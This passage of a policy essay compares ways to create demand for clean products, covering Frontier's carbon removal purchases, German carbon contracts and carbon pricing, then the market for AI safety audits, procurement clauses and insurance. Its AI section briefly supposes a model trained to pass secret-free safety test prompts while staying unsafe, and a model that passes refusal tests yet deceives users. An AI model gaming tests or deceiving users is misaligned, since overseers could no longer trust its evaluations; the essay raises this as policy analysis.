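By this comparison, Frontier is a purchasing fund that signs advance contracts, and only loosely an AMC. An entrepreneur in 2022 knew that the fund planned to spend $1 billion, but not what a successful product would earn or whether Frontier would buy it. Frontier makes a binding promise only when it signs an offtake agreement with a supplier. The supplier then has the main protection an AMC should give, because it knows the price before it builds the plant.

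There are good reasons for the discretion. If Frontier had offered everyone $370 a tonne, suppliers with low costs would have kept the difference, and the money would have gone to whichever method could expand first. Separate negotiations let Frontier pay more for an immature method that might become cheap later. A single specification covering machines, farm fields and oceans would also have been hard to write in 2022.

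This flexibility means that a lot depends on one team's judgement. If Frontier wrongly rejects a method, its inventor cannot earn the money by proving that it works, as a vaccine maker could. Frontier also has no equivalent of the vaccine copayment, which stops the subsidy if recipients don't want the vaccine. The people who benefit from a cooler climate never decide whether to accept a tonne of removal, so measurement errors are harder to notice.

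### A new industry, or a few expensive tonnes?

Frontier's best argument is that it helped create companies that would not otherwise exist. There are now hundreds of carbon removal companies, using more than 20 approaches. By the end of 2024, Frontier's buyers had made prepurchases from 33 companies and were the first customers of 26 of them. In an anonymous survey, 97% of the founders in its portfolio said Frontier had sped up their company's progress. Among the founders in the latest group of prepurchases, 67% said Frontier's launch had played a role in their decision to start a carbon removal company.

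The 67% is the most useful of these figures because it concerns whether the company would exist. But it comes from people who had just received Frontier's money, and they could say Frontier played a role even if that role was small. The other figures show that Frontier bought early and that founders were grateful. None of these figures compares Frontier's suppliers with similar companies it turned down. Microsoft was also buying during these years, and governments were introducing subsidies, so Frontier cannot take credit for the whole industry.

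Physical construction is more persuasive evidence. In 2024, Frontier's suppliers began building capacity to remove 600,000 tonnes a year, and in 2025 they began building another 1.4 million. If most of it works, deliveries will soon far exceed today's. But Microsoft has also signed large contracts with some of these suppliers, including one for 5.1 million tonnes with Stockholm Exergi, whose plant is one of the largest. So here too it is hard to tell which buyer's purchases led to the construction.

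Critics can point out that Frontier's suppliers have removed only 91,837 tonnes of CO2, about as much as Microsoft emits in 40 hours. The average contract price is more than four times the 2025 EU carbon price, so a company that only wanted to help the climate this year could have done more by paying for emission cuts. Even if suppliers deliver every contracted tonne, the total will be about 0.02% of the 7–9 billion tonnes that Microsoft estimates the world must remove each year to limit warming to 1.5°C.

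But the buyers have not yet spent most of the $679 million. At the average price, they have paid about $34 million for delivered tonnes, plus whatever they paid upfront for tonnes still to come. If a supplier with an offtake agreement fails, the buyers keep their money and can spend it elsewhere.

Whether the high price is justified depends on how much cheaper it makes later removal. Suppose Frontier spends its full $1.8 billion and, as a result, future removal costs $10 a tonne less than it would have. Even if the tonnes it bought were worth nothing, the spending would pay for itself after the world had bought

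$1.8 billion ÷ $10 = 180 million tonnes.

That is a trivial amount if removal reaches a billion tonnes a year, but it would take about 144 years to supply at the rate registries issued credits for newer methods in 2025. Frontier is therefore a reasonable bet if governments later buy on a large scale and early plants make removal cheaper. Early plants are starting to appear, but prices have not started to fall.

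## Whether buying clean products can replace restricting dirty ones

Frontier now asks its suppliers to show which public policies could sustain demand after its contracts end. Two of the policies it accepts, a carbon market and industrial regulation, are restrictions. Governments that pay for clean steel and cement also have to choose, on a much larger scale, whether to keep paying until clean production is cheap or use the payments to prepare for rules that bind everyone.

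### Three views of what buying is for

Researchers seldom defend payment alone as a complete climate policy, but US federal policy came close to relying on it. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidised clean technologies without putting an economy-wide price on CO2. Solar power provides the best argument for this approach. Once the clean product is cheaper, customers switch to save money and nobody has to force them. Subsidies are also easier to pass, because they create concentrated benefits while a carbon price imposes visible costs, as Peng explains in *What About Emissions?*

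A more common view among researchers is that buying clean products makes it easier to restrict dirty ones later. Roosevelt Institute (2025), a US think tank, argues that countries cut emissions most successfully when industrial policy comes before carbon taxes. Early support lowers the cost of complying with a later rule and creates companies that would profit from it. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls this a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey, in which a growing clean industry wins stricter policy, which makes the industry grow further. *A policy roadmap for negative emissions using direct air capture* (Meckling and Biber, 2021) applies the idea to that technology, with niche markets first and wide use later.

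Others fear that buying clean products postpones restrictions on dirty ones. According to Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, some advocates of carbon pricing worry that support for particular technologies will crowd it out. A minister can open a subsidised plant, or a company can announce a purchase, and claim to be acting while every other plant carries on as before. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, who see political advantages in starting with support, share part of this worry. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, they warn that companies may collect excessive subsidies and that countries may get stuck with an inefficient policy.

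These views lead to different predictions. If buying clean products can replace restricting dirty ones, dirty plants should close as clean ones get cheaper. If it makes later restriction easier, stricter rules should follow support. If it delays restriction, rules should stall or weaken where support is generous.

### Reaching old plants and building new ones

Restriction applies even to companies that don't want to change. The EU ETS covers 1,794 power and industrial installations in Germany, according to *European Emissions Trading*, a press release from the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), while Germany's 2024 auction produced contracts with 15 companies.

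A restriction can also close old plants. Suppose a steelmaker has already paid for its blast furnace and earns €50 on each tonne of steel after running costs. A subsidy for a rival's hydrogen plant doesn't reduce that €50 unless the rival makes enough steel to push the price down. But if each tonne of steel releases two tonnes of CO2, a €30 rise in the carbon price adds €60 to the cost of each tonne, so the steelmaker loses €10 per tonne unless it can charge more. Blömer similarly considers carbon pricing better suited than CCfDs to driving polluting technologies out of the market.

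Buying clean products is better than restricting dirty ones at getting the first clean plant built. A carbon price high enough to make hydrogen steel profitable would raise costs for every mill before anyone knew whether the process worked at full scale. A carbon contract for difference (CCfD) pays one company to test it. The company also has to put a price on its process when it bids, but Germany keeps the bids secret, so the ministry learns much more than rival steelmakers do. A government can instead impose a rule before a cheap substitute exists, as the EU did with aviation fuel, but it then has to guess what compliance will cost.

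So far, the EU ETS has done little to make German heavy industry cleaner. A study for Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2025) found that emissions from power and heat plants fell faster than those of any industrial sector it examined. Power companies could respond to the carbon price by running their cleaner plants more, and renewables were growing. Industrial emissions mostly followed domestic demand. In 2025 they fell by about 5% to 97 million tonnes, and the agency attributes the drop mainly to lower production.

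Free allowances are part of the explanation. The German government told Green members of parliament that cement makers received about 16 million free allowances in 2024 and emitted 14.5 million tonnes (Deutscher Bundestag, *Lagebild der deutschen Zementindustrie und Maßnahmen für Wettbewerbsfähigkeit und Klimaneutralität*, 2026). A cement maker still gains by cutting emissions, because it can sell the allowances it doesn't need. But the carbon price doesn't threaten its survival as long as it gets more allowances than it uses. The industry's slow progress under this lenient restriction is therefore weak evidence of what a strict one would do.

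### What it would cost to pay for all of Germany's steel

German iron and steel plants emitted 33.1 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, according to Umweltbundesamt (2025). Suppose the government paid to eliminate all of it, and that the cost gap left after the carbon price was €100 per tonne of CO2. The bill would be

33.1 million tonnes × €100 = €3.3 billion a year, or about €50 billion over 15 years.

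The 2026 CCfD auction has a budget of €5 billion for contracts of the same length, shared among all industries. Supporting steel alone would take ten times as much. Germany earned €5.4 billion from selling EU ETS allowances in 2025 (EnergyMarketPrice, 2026), so the steel payments would take about 60% of that income. Paying €100 a tonne for all 97 million tonnes of industrial emissions under the EU ETS would cost €9.7 billion a year, far more than Germany earned from allowances.

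The steel bill would be somewhat lower at today's output. Eurometal's *Germany sees another year of declining steel production* reports that production by the blast-furnace route fell 10.7% in 2025. If emissions fell in proportion, they were about 29.6 million tonnes, and the bill would be €3 billion a year. But paying mills for producing less would make no sense, and the bill would rise again if demand recovered.

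A gap of €100 is also optimistic for hydrogen steel. The Argus prices in the first section implied a gap of €250–390 per tonne of CO2. Subtracting a carbon price of €70 leaves €180–320, which would raise the yearly bill to €6–10.6 billion. Cheaper methods, such as melting more scrap, would reduce the bill, but high-quality scrap is scarce.

These estimates already assume that the EU ETS restricts emissions. Without it, the government would have to cover the €70 as well, and the bill at the optimistic gap would rise from €3.3 billion to €5.6 billion. Each €10 increase in the carbon price would save the government €331 million a year, provided mills benefited from the full increase. A government that wanted to pay for the whole sector would therefore have a strong reason to tighten the cap at the same time.

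German subsidies also do nothing to clean up the foreign mills that make much of the steel Europeans use. SteelOrbis' *WV Stahl* cites the German steel federation's estimate that a third of the steel consumed in the EU is imported.

### How little the four tools have bought so far

The tools' results so far are tiny compared with the sectors they are meant to change. The table uses the main example of each tool. For the German contracts, the share is the emissions the plants are assumed to avoid, about 1.1 million tonnes a year, divided by the 144.1 million tonnes that Umweltbundesamt reports for all German industry in 2025.

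| Tool and example | Money committed | Tonnes of CO2 promised | Tonnes delivered | Share of the sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon limit in public contracts: Buy Clean California | No separate fund | None | No published total | Unknown; all US public projects account for about 32% of emissions from construction materials |
| Carbon contract for difference: Germany's 2024 auction | Up to €2.8 billion | About 17 million over 15 years | No published total; most plants need not run before October 2027 | 0.8% of German industrial emissions |
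| Pooled pledge: First Movers Coalition | Over $19 billion of expected yearly demand by 2030 | 26 million a year by 2030 | Progress counted in deals, not tonnes | In steel, existing green plants can make about 0.003% of world output |
| Advance market commitment: Frontier | $1.8 billion, including $679 million in contracts | 1.84 million | 91,837 | All contracted tonnes equal about 0.02% of the removal the world may need each year |

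The columns combine different kinds of commitments. Germany has signed contracts, while most of the coalition's $19 billion is still pledged. Frontier's tonnes are carbon removals, while Germany's are avoided emissions that another emitter under the same cap may release instead.

Only Frontier has a published total of tonnes delivered, and it is about what German steel plants emit in a day. The small total is a fair objection to presenting these tools as a substitute for restriction today. It is a weaker objection to the claim that buying clean products prepares the way for restriction, because a first plant can lead to far larger emissions cuts than its own if others copy it.

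### Subsidies, standards and carbon prices compared

A subsidy, a standard and a carbon price can all cause the same switch to clean steel, but they divide the cost differently. Suppose a country uses 1 million tonnes of steel a year and wants a tenth of it to be clean. Conventional steel releases 1.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, and clean steel releases none. If clean steel costs an extra €100 for each tonne of CO2 avoided, it costs €180 more per tonne than conventional steel.

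| Policy | Taxpayers | Steel buyers | Reward for cutting emissions from the other 900,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for 100,000 clean tonnes | Pay €18 million | Pay nothing extra | None |
| Standard requiring 10% clean steel | Pay nothing | Pay €18 million, or €18 on each tonne | None |
| Carbon price of €100 | Receive €162 million | Pay €180 million, or €180 on each tonne | €100 per tonne of CO2 |

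The carbon price costs buyers ten times as much as the standard because it raises the price of all steel, including the tonnes that stay dirty. Most of that money goes to the state, which can return it to households or cut other taxes. Unlike the subsidy and the standard, the carbon price also encourages builders to use less steel and the other mills to save energy. The example leaves out those responses and assumes that buyers cannot switch to cheaper imports.

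In some economic models, a clean energy standard does better than carbon pricing under certain conditions. Pahle and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Goulder and co-authors that compared clean energy standards with cap-and-trade in an economy that already taxes wages and profits. For moderate emission cuts, the standard cost society less. It raises prices less, so it reduces the buying power of wages less and adds less to the harm done by existing taxes. A 2016 study by Fischer found that carbon pricing also loses some of its advantage when production can move to countries without it. Carbon pricing regains the advantage as the cuts get deeper and other countries adopt similar prices.

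*Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a government starts with subsidies and adds a carbon price later. The study's model, described in UC San Diego's *How Climate Policies That Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy*, simulates the energy system of all 50 US states up to 2050. Some scenarios had only subsidies or only a carbon price, and others started with subsidies and introduced a carbon price after ten or twenty years.

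The best quantitative evidence against the idea that buying clean products can replace restricting dirty ones comes from modeling of steady subsidies. The subsidies cut the energy system's CO2 emissions by 32% between 2015 and 2030, but after that each extra dollar achieved less. In the main scenarios, subsidies alone did not bring deep cuts by 2050. They made clean energy cheaper but left a lot of oil and gas in use.

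Starting with subsidies cost relatively little if the carbon price followed soon enough. Peng compares each path with one that imposes a carbon price from the start and has the same cumulative emissions. If that path needed a carbon price of $200 in 2050 (an invented figure), the others would need:

- $222 if the carbon price replaced subsidies within ten years (11% more)
- up to $280 if it took twenty years (40% more)
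- $334 if the subsidies also stopped and started along the way (67% more).

The longer delay also forces the country to rely more on carbon removal. Peng thinks a government facing such a steep increase would probably settle for smaller cuts.

The model assumes that the government will impose a carbon price on schedule, so it doesn't test whether subsidies make one more likely. An 11% higher price is well worth paying if ten years of subsidies lead to a carbon tax that would otherwise be impossible. If they don't, the country has paid for the subsidies and still has no carbon tax. The results also cover the whole energy system, where solar panels and electric cars can replace a lot of fossil fuel, so they are a poor guide to how quickly steel or cement would respond.

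### Did support for solar and wind lead to stricter rules?

Pahle and colleagues describe four barriers that keep climate policy weak. Clean technology may cost too much, the companies that would lose may be better organised than those that would gain, the government may lack capable institutions, and production may move to countries with weaker rules. Early support can prepare for a stricter rule by lowering one of these barriers, provided it doesn't raise another.

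The main examples are Germany and California. In the early 2000s, both aimed to get 20% of their electricity from renewables by 2020. They later raised those targets to 30% in Germany and 33% in California, then set longer-term targets of at least 80% by 2050 in Germany and 50% by 2030 in California. Solar power in Germany needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour in 2000, but by 2017 large installations cost about €70. (The paper prints €7, apparently an error in converting from cents per kilowatt-hour.) A government would be very unlikely to promise 80% renewable electricity at the old price.

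Support also changed who took part in the politics. Germany's guaranteed prices benefited manufacturers and investors outside the big utilities, which had resisted renewables. In California, green businesses helped defend the state's climate legislation against a ballot initiative in 2010. Germany also won opponents' consent by exempting companies from at least part of the surcharge that paid for renewables. By 2016 the exemptions covered more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity.

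This is good evidence that support led to more ambitious targets for clean power, but weaker evidence that it led to restrictions on dirty power. California's cap-and-trade scheme came after decades of support for renewables, but Pahle and colleagues trace it to an official team's recommendation and see it more as an extension of climate policy to new sectors than as a tightening.

They also accept that causation is very hard to show. A researcher would need to show that a barrier existed, that the early policy lowered it, and that this led to the stricter rule. Germany and California are among the world's most advanced places in climate policy, so their voters may have wanted both the support and the rules from the start. The US as a whole is a less encouraging case. Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act's subsidies but later rolled many of them back. The companies that benefited could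 not prevent this, let alone win a national carbon price.

A lenient restriction can also make it easier to adopt a stricter version later. Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle studied EU climate and energy policies in *Starting low, reaching high?* and found that a single policy can tighten over time if it controls costs, compensates reluctant parties and lets governments learn. The EU ETS, for example, first gave power stations free allowances and later made them buy allowances at auction. Pahle and colleagues, writing in 2017 while the EU was negotiating an increase in the yearly cut to the cap from 1.74% to 2.2%, thought free allowances for heavy industry may have been essential to getting that agreement. But those allowances also help explain why industry has changed so little.

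### Why steel may not follow solar

Costs in heavy industry have not fallen as they did in solar power. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Lagebild der deutschen Stahlindustrie und Maßnahmen für nachhaltige Wettbewerbsfähigkeit der Branche* (2026), the German government admits that the cost of making clean hydrogen has not fallen as it had assumed. It does not yet foresee that electrolysis, which uses electricity to make hydrogen from water, will drop in cost as much as solar panels or batteries did.

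Progress will probably be slower in clean steel than it was in solar panels. Factories make solar panels by the million and can improve the design with each batch, whereas a steel company may build one direct reduction plant in a generation. Unlike a solar panel, which needs no fuel, a hydrogen furnace also needs hydrogen every day. Cheaper electrolysers would reduce the cost of that hydrogen, but producers would still have to pay for the electricity to run them.

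Clean steel also has fewer natural allies than solar did. Solar companies were mostly newcomers that gained when coal plants closed, but in German steel, the companies building clean plants also own the blast furnaces. SteelOrbis reports that their federation wants public procurement rules to require lower-emission materials. Clean Energy Wire's *German steel industry says decarbonisation is key opportunity* describes the federation's lobbying for "lead markets", where rules or public buyers create early demand. These measures would give clean plants more customers but would not require anyone to close a blast furnace.

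Some signs suggest that companies that invest early in clean production come to defend restrictions on dirty production. The Green members of parliament who questioned the government wrote that companies such as Salzgitter, which plans to sell green steel from 2027, need the existing climate policies to stay in place. A steelmaker that has spent heavily on a clean plant loses money if the carbon price collapses and rivals with old furnaces undercut it. The government has accepted that companies that relied on an effective carbon price should not suffer for having done so.

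But the government is also asking the EU to ease the restriction. It wants to keep cutting the cap at the present rate until 2035 and then more slowly, so that some allowances remain available after 2039. It also wants more generous free allowances for some uses of heat and fuel. Critics of buying would predict these requests, but that doesn't show they are right about the cause. The government's stated reason is competitiveness, and high energy prices and cheap imports would have created the same pressure without any carbon contracts.

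International trade makes that pressure much stronger in steel than in electricity. Since January 2026, the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has charged importers for the emissions from producing steel and some other goods. The German government thinks it is too early to judge the results, but warns that foreign producers could respond by reshuffling, as suppliers can under California's limits.

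Supply-push support risks funding plants that then keep running on fossil fuel. The federal and state governments have approved about €2 billion for thyssenkrupp's direct reduction plant and €1.3 billion for Salzgitter's, which together exceed the whole 2024 CCfD round. Salzgitter's grant runs until the end of 2026, but its connection to the hydrogen network is not due until early 2030. If the pipeline is late, the government expects to treat the missing hydrogen as beyond the company's control. Running the plant on natural gas in the meantime would still cut emissions, but without a rule or a higher carbon price, the owner would have little reason to switch to hydrogen while gas was cheaper.

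### Setting the rule before the subsidies end

The evidence favours paying for the first clean plants and using restrictions for the rest, but it is much less certain that the payments will lead to the restrictions. In 2018, the Potsdam Institute's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy* similarly recommended that the German government combine coal plant closures with a higher carbon price so that the closures had a lasting effect on total emissions. Peng's advice to plan both stages from the outset is especially important for steel and cement, because falling costs may not make the later restrictions easy to pass.

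A purchase quota could connect the two stages. The proposed EU Industrial Accelerator Act includes a 5% quota for low-emission concrete, and Germany plans to issue climate requirements by June 2027 for public purchases of steel and cement. The German government cannot yet judge whether 5% is enough, because the EU has not defined how low emissions must be for concrete to qualify. If the definition includes cement already on sale, the quota may change little.

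For steel, a quota could start at what the first plants can supply and rise on fixed dates. Five per cent of Germany's 2025 output would be 1.7 million tonnes, less than Stegra's planned yearly production in Sweden. A 20% quota in 2035 would require 6.8 million tonnes, and therefore several more plants. Steelmakers could then borrow against a market that the law required to grow, while taxpayers paid only for the early plants. Owners of old furnaces would know roughly when they would start losing customers.

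Companies would still have to believe that the government will keep to those dates. Carbon contracts help a little, because the state pays more when the carbon price falls. But the contracts from the 2024 auction cover only about 1.1 million tonnes a year, so a €10 fall in the carbon price would cost Germany about €11 million annually. That is too little to stop a government from weakening the cap when its steel industry is losing jobs.

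## Who buys AI safety tools now, and what makes them buy

AI safety tools are products and services that make AI systems safer or show how safe they are. Like clean steel, they benefit many people who don't pay for them. But a carmaker that buys clean steel still gets steel, whereas a company that pays for an audit of its AI system gets only a report, which may be unfavourable. Most companies need another reason to buy an audit, such as a customer, insurer or regulator who asks to see the report.

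### Five kinds of tool

*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a memo to the UK government by two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the field into alignment, security, auditing, risk management and the authentication of AI-generated content. The table groups the tools slightly differently, to show who would pay for each.

| Kind | What it does | Who benefits | Who would pay |
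|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and audits | Measure what a system can do and check its developer's safety claims | Customers, regulators and the public | Developers that have to prove a claim; customers choosing a supplier |
| Monitoring | Detects errors and misuse while a system is running | The company using the system and the people it affects | Companies that use AI, such as banks |
| Security | Stops outsiders from stealing or disrupting a system | The developer, and anyone a stolen system could harm | Developers |
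| Verification hardware | Shows what computing chips are doing, for example to check that their owner is keeping to an agreement | Governments and companies that do not trust one another | Governments; chipmakers if a rule requires it |
| Alignment methods | Make a system pursue the goals its developer intended | Everyone the system could affect | Developers, charities and governments |

Developers have the clearest reason to pay for security, because a stolen model costs them money. They will also pay for alignment methods that fix faults their customers notice, but they have less commercial reason to prevent rare disasters. Hardly any private buyers have a reason to buy verification hardware until there is an agreement to verify.

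Assessors told a workshop in Glasgow that monitoring is the service customers request least, according to Pratt in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* Pratt works for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups. Yet companies that use AI should want monitoring, since they suffer when a system fails.

### Why companies buy too little

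AI assurance means assessing AI systems and reporting to others how far they can be trusted. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* names four barriers: benefits that go to others, poor information, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failures.

An invented example shows the first barrier. A flaw in an AI system is expected to cause £10 million of damage, of which the developer would bear £1 million and other people the rest. An audit that halves the risk costs £2 million. It would save society £5 million but the developer only £500,000, so the developer doesn't buy it. The £1.5 million shortfall is analogous to the cost gap for clean steel. A government could pay it, or make the developer liable for more of the damage. The developer would save money by buying the audit if it bore more than 40% of the damage (£2 million ÷ £5 million).

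Customers also struggle to tell a careful assessment from a superficial one. If the careful one costs £100,000, the superficial one costs £20,000 and both end in a similar certificate, the careful assessor will lose business. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found that the country had no system for checking whether assurance products work. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) cites a World Privacy Forum review in which 38% of AI governance tools mentioned, recommended or used metrics that could lead to harm.

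Outside assessors also need access that only the developer can give. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes access ranging from reading documents to examining a model's inner workings. Companies worry that giving access could expose trade secrets or weaken their security. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted a secure environment for evaluations, which could ease that worry. A developer could still refuse access or choose an assessor who asks for less.

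The other two barriers also occur in the steel industry. Toolmakers hesitate to develop tests because they don't know which ones future rules will require. Customers wait for technical standards before buying, but the people writing the standards have little experience of what works.

### What the UK's £1 billion market includes

DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK and employed about 12,600 people. The often-quoted £1.01 billion is their gross value added, roughly their sales minus what they spent on goods and services from other firms, so their revenue would be higher.

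Only 84 of the firms specialise in assurance. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that adopted AI and assure it in-house. The specialists account for £360 million of the total, or about £4.3 million each. Since the in-house group is included, part of the "market" seems to be work companies do for themselves. The total also covers consulting and training but leaves out charities and universities, so it is a poor measure of spending on the five kinds of tool above.

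The forecasts also need care because they rest on different assumptions. Frontier Economics, which produced the estimate for DSIT, expects £6.53 billion by 2035, or growth of about 18% a year, if recent growth continues, even if many of the barriers remain. DSIT's later roadmap gives £18.8 billion for the same year, or about 30% annual growth, if the country removes barriers to adopting AI.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways cite a much higher forecast by the investment firm Juniper Ventures, in which the world market grows from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The market would have to more than double every year. The 2023 figure is also hard to reconcile with DSIT's £1.01 billion (about $1.3 billion) for the UK, which surely does not have 80% of the world market. The two estimates must cover different things.

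According to DSIT, most customers buy assurance services to protect their reputation, and demand is strongest in industries that already check their products carefully, such as finance and pharmaceuticals. UK customers also increasingly cite foreign laws, including the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law, when they look for these services, so some UK demand comes from other governments' restrictions.

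### What governments require when they buy AI

US federal agencies now attach detailed conditions to AI contracts. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), covers large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It carries out an executive order against "woke AI", so it focuses on accuracy and political neutrality. Vendors must supply model or system cards, which describe how they trained the system, what they did to reduce risks and how it scored on accuracy and bias tests (GovCIO Media, *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*). The memo took effect in March 2026 and will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it (Digital Policy Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*).

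Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many federal agencies, has partly addressed vendor self-evaluation with a newer contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run its own automated tests of a model's safety, truthfulness and bias, and may suspend the model's use at any time. A vendor must give notice within seven days if a material change weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful.

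The clause applies only to AI that the government buys, not to AI that a contractor uses internally. The vendor has 72 hours to report a material violation, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its normal regulations and still has to go through formal rulemaking, so the terms may change.

UK purchasing rules are less developed. DSIT said in 2024 that it wanted to make AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment tool, part of government procurement "in the medium term". Participants at a 2026 workshop held by the trade association techUK said that buyers rarely request model cards because most procurement staff can't interpret them (WiredGov).

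Defence is a promising customer because AI failures there can do so much harm. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026), a study by the Alan Turing Institute with Imperial College London, found that defence and security bodies want outside assessors partly to check suppliers' claims and partly because they lack skilled staff. Slow procurement, limits on sharing information and confusion about what assessors offer make it harder for these bodies to hire them.

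The UK's September 2025 roadmap focuses on improving the supply of assurance. It sets up a group to draft a code of ethics and define the skills assessors need, with the aim of certifying assessors later. DSIT decided it was too early to certify assessment methods, because doing so could imply agreement on best practice where there is none. The roadmap also created an £11 million fund, a supply-push measure that will award grants for new assurance methods and was due to open to applicants in spring 2026.

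The AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI for the UK government, could be a regular customer for new tests. So far, two reports from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describe it mainly as a research body that develops and tests safeguards itself and gives grants to others. Neither mentions a budget for buying tools from outside suppliers.

The EU creates demand more by regulating than by buying. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce risks, document serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways expect each duty to create customers for particular tools. Developers can do much of the work in-house, so the law does not guarantee sales to independent firms.

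### What would replace the declaration and the limit

Public purchasing is the closest match to Buy Clean, and US AI contracts already have equivalents of some parts of Buy Clean's system of environmental product declarations (EPDs) and limits.

| Element | Buy Clean California | US federal AI contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | EPD for one plant, calculated under common rules | Model or system card from the vendor |
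| Who checks it | An independent reviewer | Mostly the vendor, though the government may run tests |
| Measure | Emissions per unit of material | Scores on various tests |
| Limit | A published number for each material | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
| Changes to the product | An EPD lasts about five years | Notice of harmful changes within seven days |

The limit is still missing, and one candidate is a maximum failure rate on a safety test. Suppose an agency tries 2,000 prompts designed to extract dangerous instructions and allows a failure rate of up to 1%. A model that produces them 18 times (0.9%) passes, and one that produces them 24 times (1.2%) fails. But with 2,000 prompts, chance alone could move either result by about 0.4 percentage points, so the test can't show which model is safer. The agency would need far more prompts or a margin around the limit.

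A vendor that knows the prompts can also train its model to refuse them but leave it unsafe in other ways. The agency could keep the prompts secret and replace them regularly, which would give test developers steady business but make the limit harder to compare from year to year. Refusing dangerous requests is also only one part of safety, since a model could pass this test and still deceive its users.

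Another option is to require a sound process instead of a score. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and the UK's national accreditation service is piloting accreditation for firms that certify companies against it. Certification shows that a company has procedures, much as an environmental policy shows that a steelmaker has thought about its emissions, but it doesn't show how the product performs. A more promising idea, which Pratt reports from the Glasgow summit, is to standardise how assessors carry out evaluations so that the tests can change as models do.

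The best starting point is probably to require an independent test using a standard method and to publish the result, without setting a limit it must meet. California's experience suggests that suppliers will disclose data if buyers ask for it, but also that a lenient first stage can last a long time.

Buyers can weaken AI safety as well as strengthen it, a risk that did not arise with steel. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explains that an early draft of the GSA clause would have overridden vendors' safety policies and let the government use their systems for "any lawful Government purpose". The June draft dropped that licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause still overrides any vendor policy that conflicts with it.

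### Is government a big enough customer?

Steelmakers can satisfy a small public buyer by sending it the clean steel they already make. A software company, by contrast, can copy a safer model for every customer at little cost. A small customer may therefore have more influence over an AI developer than over a steelmaker, if the change it asks for is inexpensive. A developer that earns $100 million a year in profit from government contracts would spend $10 million on a test required to keep them.

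The influence is much weaker if the change puts off other customers. Suppose government provides 3% of a developer's sales, at the same profit margin as the rest. The developer would give up the government contracts rather than accept a change that lost it more than 3.1% of its other sales (3 ÷ 97). It could also avoid the choice through the AI equivalent of reshuffling, by selling government a separate version with extra filters and leaving everyone else's unchanged.

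Purchasing rules are more likely to affect the whole market if they cover things that a developer can't easily do for only one customer, such as protecting the model from theft or testing it before any release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside assessment of the leading AI companies' company-wide safety and security practices. If an agency required such an assessment, every customer of the developers that agreed to it would benefit.

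In a dispute in early 2026, the US Department of Defense reportedly demanded that Anthropic allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that all federal agencies were then ordered to stop using the company's technology. The government was willing to use its whole purchasing power against one developer, but the threat did not get Anthropic to agree before the order. This is a single case, and the government was asking for fewer restrictions on use. A developer might agree more readily to another safety test.

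### Insurers and voluntary commitments

Insurers can reward safety even where no purchasing rule requires it. techUK's *Understanding AI insurance and the role it plays in AI assurance* describes how insurers set premiums according to what a system decides, how much harm it could do and what safeguards it has. For a company paying £200,000 a year for cover, a £60,000 audit pays for itself in a year if it lowers the premium by 30%.

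The insurer can't offer that discount until it knows that audited systems cause fewer losses. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* expects insurance and assurance to strengthen each other eventually, but warns that insurance can't readily increase demand because it needs much of the same groundwork that assurance still lacks. Insurance also mainly covers legal liability, so an insurer has no reason to charge for the risk of a harm that the law doesn't make the developer pay for. A premium also wouldn't reflect the full risk of a disaster that costs more than the policy covers.

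In *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, Wahl agrees that demand for outside assurance is far too low. Wahl's company, Armilla, sells AI liability insurance, so it has a financial stake in the question but also a reason to find out which assessments predict losses.

Leading developers made voluntary safety commitments at the international AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Toolmakers can't borrow against these commitments, just as suppliers can't borrow against the First Movers Coalition's pledges. The safety commitments may create even less outside demand, because a developer can test its own models, while a carmaker can't make its own steel. Some developers do buy expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with Gryphon Scientific, since acquired by Deloitte, on testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In 2024 the UK government said it would build on the voluntary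 commitments with binding rules for the few companies making the most powerful systems, but it has not yet passed such a law.

### Three proposals for creating more demand

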